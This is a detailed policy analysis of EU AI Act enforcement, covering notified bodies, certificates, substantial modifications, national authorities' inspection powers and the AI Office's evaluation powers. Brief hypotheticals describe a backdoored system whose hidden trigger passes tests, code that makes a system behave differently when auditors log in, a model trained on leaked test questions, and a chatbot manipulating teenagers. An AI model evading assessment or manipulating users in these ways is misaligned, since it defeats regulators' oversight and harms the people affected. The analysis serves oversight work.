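Systems for most of the listed uses will therefore go on sale without an outside assessment. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the different kinds of risk in these uses, such as discrimination. It describes limiting outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The argument from inexperience is reasonable for 2027, but certifiers won't gain experience with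 hiring tools if they never assess them.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise the self-assessment procedure for its lack of follow-up. The provider checks its own quality management system once, and no outsider later checks whether it follows its procedures. They argue that a single check is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because much depends on how the organisation handles later changes. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment. They acknowledge that other scholars object to notified bodies because these have contracts with the providers they assess. Sending hiring tools to a notified body would add follow-up checks, but the body would still depend financially on the provider.

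Jacobs and colleagues also find a gap in the AI Act's rules for products. An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even in the highest risk class. Custom software that informs treatment decisions, where an error could kill a patient, may fall outside the high-risk rules unless it also has one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

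### What a notified body examines

Annex VII of the Act sets out the full procedure, which applies to biometric systems that need a notified body:

1. **Quality management system.** The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. It submits its internal procedures for design, testing, data handling and monitoring after sale, and the notified body checks them against Article 17 of the Act.
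2. **Technical documentation.** The notified body examines the provider's file on the system, including how the provider built and tested it.
3. **Data sets.** Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system. It may get this access remotely.
4. **Further tests.** The notified body can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
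5. **The trained model.** The notified body can get access to the model and its relevant parameters if this is necessary to assess compliance, if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and if it gives reasons for its request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.
6. **Decision.** The notified body issues a certificate or a reasoned refusal. If the training data were the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.

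Step 5 makes white-box access a last resort. This seems sensible for a triage tool, since the data and further tests can show how well the tool ranks older patients. It is much less suitable for backdoors, because a system with a hidden trigger will probably pass the tests, and the notified body will then have little ground to claim that they were insufficient.

For AI in regulated products, the notified body follows the product law's procedure and adds parts of Annex VII. The original Act added the examination of documents and the tests, but not the review of the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues point out that some products could therefore get a certificate without anyone outside the company checking how the provider worked. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added the quality review but dropped the tests. Jacobs and colleagues criticised that proposal, and the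 final text requires both the review and the tests.

### After the certificate

After certification, the notified body must audit the provider periodically to check that it still follows its approved procedures. The provider must open its premises and share the necessary information. Annex VII doesn't set an interval, though current medical device law requires an audit at least once a year. The notified body may retest the certified systems during these audits but doesn't have to, so a provider could pass every audit without anyone outside the company testing its model again.

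A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists, according to Article 44 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. A triage tool certified in autumn 2028 would need a reassessment by autumn 2033. If its provider retrained it every three months, the hospital would receive about 20 versions in that time, so the certificate could still be valid when the assessment no longer describes the tool in use.

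A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire. Its provider must keep the declaration of conformity up to date, but a provider whose hiring tool passed self-assessment in 2027 could still rely on that assessment in 2037 if nobody had substantially modified the tool.

If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the notified body sets. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. It must also tell the other notified bodies about certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a more lenient assessor.

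A certificate can also become invalid because of the notified body's failings. If the national authority withdraws a body's designation, certificates that the body should never have issued become invalid. The others can remain valid for nine months only if an authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body immediately takes responsibility for them. If few bodies are competent to assess a product, its provider may struggle to find a replacement.

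### Which changes need a new assessment

A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system. The provider probably doesn't have to redo the whole assessment, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, says tests need not be repeated for aspects the change doesn't affect.

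*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several cases that show how hard the definition is to apply. It is part of a series from the think tank CERRE that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Retraining does not require a new assessment if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment and the results stay within the limits set there. For example, a company might regularly retrain its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. For systems that continue to learn, the Act refers to planned changes to the system "and its performance", so a plan that only promises to retrain every year is probably not enough.

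The limits should also be measured against the version originally assessed. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the previous one, a triage tool that recognises 96% of urgent cases can fall to 91% in five updates without exceeding the limit.

A silent update to an underlying model is harder to handle. A hiring tool may depend on another company's language model, which that company may replace with a newer version without the tool's provider knowing. The definition isn't limited to changes that the provider itself makes, so a new assessment is probably due if the replacement was not part of the plan and makes the tool less accurate for some applicants. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A careful provider would use this agreement to secure advance notice of new versions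 and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

Schnurr also describes a hospital that connects AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The ward system has not changed, but it now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with, and its alarms may become less reliable. Probably neither vendor has made a substantial modification, yet the patients face a new risk. The definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so monitoring in use may be the only way to detect a risk like this.

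A deployer may also start using a system on a new group of people. For example, a retailer might buy a tool that its provider had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and staff records and uses the tool to decide on promotions, the change is probably substantial, because it adds a different listed use, new data and new functions. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only starts using the tool for all its vacancies.

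The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the context and conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those instructions mention only entry-level jobs, ranking candidates for management looks like a new purpose. However, a substantial modification must also be a change to the AI system, and the retailer has not altered the software, so a court might treat this as misuse of an unmodified system. The same doubt would arise if a hospital used an adult triage tool on children. A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and is responsible for its assessment.

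It can be unclear whether a change to a safety filter requires a new assessment. Suppose the triage tool has a rule that puts every patient with chest pain in the top category, whatever the model proposes. Removing that rule without having planned for it would almost certainly require a new assessment. Making the rule stricter might also require one, depending on the test used. The test in the Act is whether the change affects compliance, which could include an improvement, while the test in the Blue Guide is whether the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, takes a similar approach to the Blue Guide. One factor, for example, is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible.

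The Blue Guide's test seems better for safety filters, because a provider that needs a new certificate to close a security hole may leave it open longer. But a stricter filter can still do harm. If it makes the triage tool put more patients in the top category, everyone else waits longer, so the provider should test the change even if it was meant as an improvement.

Who decides whether a change requires a new assessment may matter as much as the definition. Under the full Annex VII procedure, the provider must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The provider of a self-assessed hiring tool makes this decision alone, and saves time and money if it decides the change is minor.

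Providers of older, exempt systems have an even stronger incentive to call a change minor, because one significant design change makes all the requirements apply at once. These systems also have no initial assessment under the Act to compare the change against.

In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical device software does, and performance thresholds where feasible. Examples would help most with filters and updated models. To cover cases where a system is extended to a wider user group, the AI Office would also have to decide whether a new use of unchanged software counts as a change to the system.

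### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes at the same time as the medical device itself. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
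- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass, and how users will receive and learn about the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still needs one, and the manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

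For the triage tool, a plan might allow retraining on records from more hospitals, provided each new version still recognises at least 95% of urgent patients in every age group. A version that ranked older patients too low would fail before release. If the plan only required an average of 95% across all patients, the same version might pass.

The AI Act's exception for planned changes is similar, but an outsider doesn't always review the plan. If a system needs a notified body, that body can examine the planned changes as part of the technical documentation. The provider of a self-assessed system both writes and approves its own plan. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A hiring-tool provider could describe future updates so loosely that almost none would count as unforeseen, and a regulator might not read the plan until something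 had gone wrong. The FDA avoids this by reviewing the plan first, but its method covers only medical devices.

### Who can certify, and on whose behalf

To become a notified body under the AI Act, an organisation applies to its national authority, which checks its independence and competence. The designation covers only particular types of system. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for product laws, biometric uses and AI technologies, and authorities can combine these codes. For example, a triage tool built on a language model would need a notified body whose designation covers both medical devices and generative AI.

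No reliable count of the bodies designated under the AI Act appears to have been published so far, although the Commission must keep a public list. Capacity is a known problem. The European Union's amending regulation gives delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The amendment is meant to speed up designation. An organisation can apply under the AI Act and a product law in a single application if that product law provides for this. One AI Act designation can cover several product laws. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

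The amendment's preamble describes this last arrangement as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin in August 2028. The article sets only the deadline for applications, so existing bodies may be able to continue while they wait for a decision. A provider that plans to sell a triage tool in autumn 2028 should ask its notified body about this possible gap well beforehand.

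Under Article 75(1e), the Commission is responsible for the pre-sale assessment of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. National authorities still supervise most AI in regulated products, so the main examples will probably be biometric, such as a system that infers customers' emotions and is provided by the company that trained the underlying model.

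The provider of such a system applies to the Commission, which must delegate the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can end the delegation immediately if the body does the work badly. This should prevent a provider from picking a lenient assessor. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, and Article 75(1e) doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the body's tests, which is what the technical agency did in Gujarat.

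## What national authorities in the EU can demand from a provider

A market surveillance authority can investigate an AI system on its own initiative, whereas a notified body examines a system because the provider has applied for a certificate. The authority can also investigate the many hiring and credit-scoring tools that providers certify themselves.

National authorities get their powers from two laws. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs how they check products of all kinds after sale (EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and adds access to data sets and source code. EU countries must give their authorities the powers in the 2019 regulation through national law, and may require court approval before an authority uses them.

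The added rights to data sets and source code concern high-risk systems, so on a plain reading authorities can't use them before December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Authorities can now use the general inspection powers to enforce rules that already apply, such as the Act's bans. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

Which authority investigates depends on the system. The device regulator normally investigates a triage tool that is a medical device, and the financial supervisor normally investigates a bank's credit-scoring system. The data protection authority, or another body with similar guarantees of independence, investigates police systems.

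### From documents to source code

An authority can demand four kinds of access, and every demand must be proportionate to the suspected problem. Source code is the only kind it cannot demand until other checks have failed.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and technical information | The provider's claims, its test results and the faults it knew about | Anything the provider never wrote down or left out |
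| Training, validation and test data | Missing groups, biased examples and tests that were too small | How the finished system treats new cases |
| Inspection, on site or remote | Daily practice and the version actually running | Faults that nobody at the provider has noticed |
| Source code | Fixed rules, training goals and hidden instructions | Most of what a model learned from its data |

A national authority can demand documents such as dated test reports, which can show when a provider learned of a fault. An outsider can't find this out by querying the system. The authority can also demand details of the supply chain and of other products with the same technical characteristics. If one employer's hiring tool is faulty, the authority can use these details to find where else the same software is in use.

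Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, where they need it for their work. Providers may have to give this access remotely. The training data for a hiring tool, for example, may show that the model learned from the choices of recruiters who rarely hired older women.

An authority can use the test data to find out what the provider never properly checked. Suppose a provider tested its tool on 5,000 past applications. Only 60 came from qualified women over 55, and the tool wrongly rejected ten of them, or 17%, compared with 10% of all qualified applicants. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 28%, so the test can't establish whether the tool treats these women worse. The authority would have to run a larger test to find out, but it would already know that the provider had no good evidence on this question.

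**Inspection.** Inspectors can arrive unannounced and enter any premises the provider uses for its business. They could compare the version of the system on the servers with the one described in the technical file, or find test results that the file omits. Article 74(5) also allows remote inspection, which suits software that runs in a distant data centre but may let the provider's staff control what the inspectors see.

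Authorities can also acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. For an online hiring tool, an official could open an ordinary customer account under another name, which would help catch a provider that shows auditors a special version. Authorities may use any kind of information as evidence, so a researcher's test results or an employee's leaked email could support a case.

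### What source code says about a trained model

Under Article 74(13), an authority gets source code only after a reasoned request. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Reading the code of conventional software can answer most questions about what it does, because the code contains the rules that programmers wrote. A trained model's code mostly describes how to build and train it, while its behaviour depends largely on the weights it learned from data. If two companies trained models with identical code on different application records, one could end up with a tool that favours men and the other with a tool that favours women, and an inspector could not discover this difference by reading the code.

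Code is more useful for the parts of the system around the model. It could show that a hiring tool deducts points for gaps in employment before the CV reaches the model, or that training rewarded the model for copying past recruiters. It could also contain an instruction to behave differently when an auditor logs in. An auditor might never discover such an instruction from queries alone, so a suspicion of this kind justifies the trouble of requesting the code.

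It is unclear whether an authority can also demand the weights. Annex VII expressly gives a notified body access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but Article 74(13) mentions only source code. An authority could argue that weights are technical data about the product, which it can demand under the 2019 regulation. The provider could reply that weights deserve at least as much protection as code. A practical compromise would be to give the authority access through a secure interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

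A provider may claim that its system isn't high-risk, since the Act allows some exceptions even for uses it lists as high-risk. If the authority has sufficient reason to doubt the claim, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification. The authority would probably have to start with its general powers, because the provider could dispute its special right to data sets until it has decided whether the system is high-risk.

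### Confidentiality and strict necessity

Article 78 limits authorities' "full access" by allowing them to request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers. An authority that suspects that a hiring tool ranks mothers too low could probably demand the application records of men and childless women too, since it needs them for comparison. It would struggle to justify demanding the provider's plans for an unrelated product.

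The authority must protect trade secrets, secure the data against hackers, and delete data it no longer needs for the original purpose. These duties limit what the authority may do with a secret, but they don't give the provider a general right to withhold it. The 2019 regulation also requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. A rejected applicant might therefore learn that a tool was unfair, but not how it worked.

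If an authority deletes the data after closing its case on one version of the triage tool, it may have nothing to compare with when complaints arise about the next version. It could reduce this problem by keeping its own results as totals, without patients' records.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only staff of the market surveillance authority with the right security clearance may read it.

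### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body may know more about discrimination than a product regulator but have no right to inspect software. Article 77 of the AI Act gives such bodies access to documents about high-risk systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, if they need the documents for their work.

The 2026 amendment changed how the body gets documents, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows. Under the original text, the body could request them itself and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it asks that authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if it doesn't already have them. The authority must do so "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days.

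If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can make a reasoned request for tests. The authority must then organise them within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. This matters because the choice of test cases can decide the result. A technical team might compare men with women and find no difference, while an equality body that has heard from mothers returning to work would ask to compare CVs that mention parental leave with CVs that don't.

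The new route spares providers from answering the same question twice, but the equality body now depends on how quickly and willingly another authority acts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries implement the Act, found in June 2026 that all 27 member states had listed their fundamental rights bodies, but six had not named any authority to supervise AI systems, so an equality body in those countries would have had no authority to ask.

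Article 77 leaves these bodies' other powers intact, and data protection authorities have strong ones. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported on how the country's tax administration handled childcare benefits. The administration used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one indicator of risk, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the administration still held records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality, which it didn't need to decide on benefits. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

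Parents could not have learned from letters about their own benefits that nationality affected the score. A list of the model's inputs is enough to establish this, so investigators can uncover serious discrimination from documents alone. But by the time the authority reported, the administration had used nationality in this way for years. The case was also simpler than many future ones, because the administration was responsible for both the model and its use and so couldn't blame a supplier for missing information.

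### A hiring system built on another company's model

Suppose that in March 2028 a national authority receives complaints about a hiring tool. Women who took parental leave say the tool has ranked them lower since January. The tool's provider built it on another company's language model.

The authority obtains the provider's documents and test data and runs its own test. It prepares 400 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one gives parental leave as the reason for a two-year gap and the other gives travel. The tool ranks the parental-leave CV lower in 290 pairs. If the reason made no difference, it would do so in about 200, give or take 20.

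The provider replies that it hasn't changed its own software and suspects that the model company replaced the model in January. The provider's contract should entitle it to the information it needs, but the model company has sent only a general description. The authority writes to the model company and gets no useful answer either.

Under Article 75(3), an authority that can't conclude its investigation of a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model, despite all appropriate efforts, can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The procedure for requests between national authorities applies with the necessary changes, so the authority must first make all reasonable investigations and then enclose its evidence. A request for everything about the model would probably fail, so the authority would do better to ask whether the version behind the tool changed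 in January and whether the model company compared how the old and new versions treat parental leave.

The AI Office has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant to whether the hiring tool complies with the Act. If it doesn't have the information, it can use its powers to get it from the company that provides the model. The national authority can't insist on a particular document, because the AI Office decides what is relevant.

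Under the 2019 regulation, an authority may refuse another's request if the applicant hasn't shown that the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. Both grounds seem to apply to the AI Office, and staffing could make the second important. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the Commission's evaluation unit in July 2026. If each of the 27 countries sent one request a month, the AI Office would receive 324 a year. Other staff could handle some of them, but questions about how two versions of a model differ need technical judgement.

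Suppose the AI Office confirms that the model changed on 14 January and supplies a summary of the company's tests, none of which covered career breaks. The national authority has a likely cause, but it still can't rerun the tests or examine the weights. It also must not disclose the confidential details.

The authority may not have needed the AI Office's reply to reach a finding. The paired CVs already show how the tool treats parental leave, and the tool's provider is responsible for that regardless of who made the model. Information about the model matters more for the remedy, because the provider has to know whether going back to the old version would solve the problem. An authority that waited for the reply before making a finding could needlessly leave applicants exposed for another month.

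If one company had made both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office would be in charge, and the national authority could only ask it to take up the matter. The AI Office would have four months to say whether it intended to act. If instead the tool's provider were based in another EU country, the authority could ask its counterpart there for information it couldn't obtain itself, again with a 30-day limit.

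### How ready the authorities are

EU countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's count as of 17 June 2026.

| Progress | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named (for market surveillance and for designating notified bodies) | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
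| Draft law, announcement or only one authority named | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's law on the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026 and gives the Federal Network Agency a central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

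Denmark's position is less certain. The Future of Life Institute lists three Danish market surveillance authorities under a law in force since August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a 6 August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., says the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. One possible explanation is that the 2025 law doesn't cover all the duties that began to apply in August 2026.

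*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's public list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 EU countries in March 2026. A version of the list on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marks three of its eight entries as provisional. But it also leaves out Denmark and Finland, which had national laws in force, so it understates how many countries had chosen a contact point.

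The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a very different figure, citing an initial EU list. That number is hard to reconcile with the slow pace of appointments, unless the list consists largely of existing regulators for other products and services. It doesn't mean that 2,000 offices are able to test a hiring model.

Countries have also chosen different structures. Cyprus has given all the tasks to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Sector regulators know their fields, but each of the 15 may need someone who can evaluate a model. Hungary has appointed a government minister as its market surveillance authority. The Act requires these authorities to act independently and impartially, which may be difficult for a minister if the system under investigation belongs to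 another part of the government.

A country that names an authority must also give it the powers to inspect and punish in national law. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found that only four of 21 countries surveyed (Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia) had a national AI law in force by June. Existing product regulators may already have most of the inspection powers from earlier laws, but a new body, such as the commission Poland plans to create, has to get them from the new law.

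Much less is known about staff and skills. Article 70 requires enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. Each country had to report on its authorities' money and staff by August 2025, and must report again every two years. In a reminder that June, the European Commission also asked countries to assess whether these resources were adequate (*National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). No EU-wide figures from the replies appear to be public. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules for hiring tools begin.

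Authorities can ask the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, for advice, though they may have to pay for it. Countries may also let authorities recover the cost of an investigation from a provider that broke the rules, but they recover nothing if the system turns out to be lawful. At a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 November 2026, countries compared how market surveillance was going, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

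New York's city agency missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in published hiring audits. A European authority with full access to a provider's data could do equally badly if nobody on its staff knew which comparison to run.

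## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

National authorities check AI systems, but under Article 88 of the AI Act only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. It has given this work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs help with its own investigation can ask the Commission to use its powers.

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act describes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026.

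### From monitoring to recall

The AI Office would normally use its powers in the order below, but the Act doesn't require it to go through every step.

| Step | When the AI Office can use it | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | At any time | Nothing |
| Alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | When the panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | Nothing directly |
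| Structured dialogue | Before a request for information, access or measures | Nothing for declining |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | A fine for false, incomplete or missing answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | A fine for refusing access |
| Measures (Article 93) | When they are necessary and appropriate | A fine for not complying |

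Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies if a provider breaks the underlying duties, for example by failing to assess a risk.

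**Monitoring.** The AI Office checks, among other things, whether companies that signed the Code of Practice keep to it. A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office. In the hiring example, the tool's provider could complain that the model company had withheld information about its January update. The provider would have to name the rules it thinks the model company broke and explain why. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

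The Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the scientific panel in June 2026 for two years. Most work at universities, and no more than three come from any one country. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if one member acts as rapporteur and at least a third of the members agree. The Commission doesn't have to act in either case.

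The Act sets no time limit for structured dialogues between the AI Office and a provider, and it doesn't say what they must cover. It says only that a dialogue before an evaluation can cover the provider's internal tests and safeguards. A dialogue can spare both sides a poorly targeted formal request. But the fines for false answers apply to formal requests, so a provider that misleads the AI Office in a dialogue seems to risk less.

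**Requests for information.** The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the purpose, the legal basis, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if their answer is misleading.

### Evaluating a model

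Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can then test the model itself or have independent experts do so. A national authority may see a high-risk system's source code only after other checks have failed, but Article 92 sets no such condition for the source code of general-purpose models. Under the same article, the AI Office must request information from the provider before evaluating compliance, but not before investigating a systemic risk.

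Detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists the access that the Commission can demand:

- an interface for sending queries, or the company's own internal access
- source code and model weights
- the computers on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testing it.

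The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The rules list model weights explicitly, so there is no doubt about whether "source code" includes them. A provider may not impose technical limits that substantially hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. Otherwise, an audit that needs three million queries could fail because the provider's interface was too slow.

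The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that saw the test questions could train the next version on them, and the model would then pass without being safer. But logs also help to detect misuse. If an intruder gained access to an evaluator's account while the model's filters were off, the provider might have no record of what the intruder did. The evaluators would therefore need secure records of their own.

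When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert had a contract with the provider or any other provider in the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against the expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them. The provider can object to the appointment, giving reasons, but can't veto it. The Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts about the expert's independence arise later or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

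The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public tender, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment is quick but may lead to conflicts of interest. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, among the members. Apollo has a contract with OpenAI, so he would be a poor choice to evaluate OpenAI's models, however knowledgeable he is. But if the Commission avoided everyone with recent ties to any developer, it would lose many of the people who have tested these models most closely.

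### Orders, fines and the right to reply

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider meet its general duties, such as those on documentation and copyright, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can also request that the provider reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

The first of these powers doesn't cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company that assesses its risks badly, but it apparently needs an evaluation before it can order particular safeguards. The article doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is a much harsher measure. A recall still has to be necessary and appropriate, and a court would probably expect solid evidence that it is.

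The effect of a recall depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers use it over the internet, the company can switch off access in the EU within hours. If they have downloaded the weights, the company can stop further downloads but can't retrieve existing copies, so the Commission would need to act before release or very soon after.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and close the matter. This can bring quicker improvements than a long dispute, but only if the commitments are specific enough to check. For example, a promise to block live internet access during every test would be much easier to enforce than a promise to "strengthen containment".

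The implementing rules let the Commission act faster in emergencies. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures based on a provisional finding that the provider broke the law. For example, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission must open formal proceedings to fine a provider. It can demand information or evaluate a model before then, so opening proceedings doesn't give it new ways to investigate. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply has a maximum length, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

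The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received these findings. It then receives only the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file, and they may not pass on what they learn. This means the engineers who best understand the provider's model can't comment on all the evidence. But the file may contain a competitor's secrets or a statement from a customer who depends on the provider, and showing those to the provider's staff could cause serious harm.

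The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart this period.

### AI systems under the AI Office

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, mainly those built on their provider's own model or into the largest online platforms and search engines. It has separate powers over these systems and can't use those powers to enforce the rules for models. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from banks, police or border authorities, even where one company made both the model and the system.

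One company can fall under both sets of powers. If its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Office would use Articles 88 to 94. If its chatbot didn't tell users they were talking to a machine, the Office would use Articles 75 to 75d. Until the high-risk rules apply, the Office can use its powers over AI systems only to enforce rules that already apply, such as the bans and the transparency duties.

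| | General-purpose models (Articles 88 to 94) | AI systems (Articles 75 to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the company | It must answer | It must answer a binding decision but not a simple request |
| Inspection of premises | Not listed | On site or remote |
| Order to keep records | Not listed | Yes |
| Outside experts | Can evaluate the model | Can help to monitor and audit compliance |
| Binding commitments | For reducing systemic risks | For complying with any relevant rule |
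| Daily penalties | Not listed | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A decision obliges the company to answer completely, though it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Under Article 99, fines can reach 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for a misleading answer, 3% or €15 million for disobeying a decision, and 7% or €35 million for using a banned practice.

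The AI Office can inspect a company's premises but must apply for a court's permission where national law requires it. The national judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful. This prevents courts in 27 countries from setting different standards, but a company that later wins at the Court of Justice can't undo the search.

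An order to keep records may be more useful than an inspection. For example, the AI Office might suspect a platform's chatbot of manipulating teenagers, which could fall under one of the Act's bans. If the platform normally deletes conversations after 30 days, most of the evidence could be gone before inspectors arrive, but an early order would preserve it. The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors, or borrow investigators from national authorities with their agreement.

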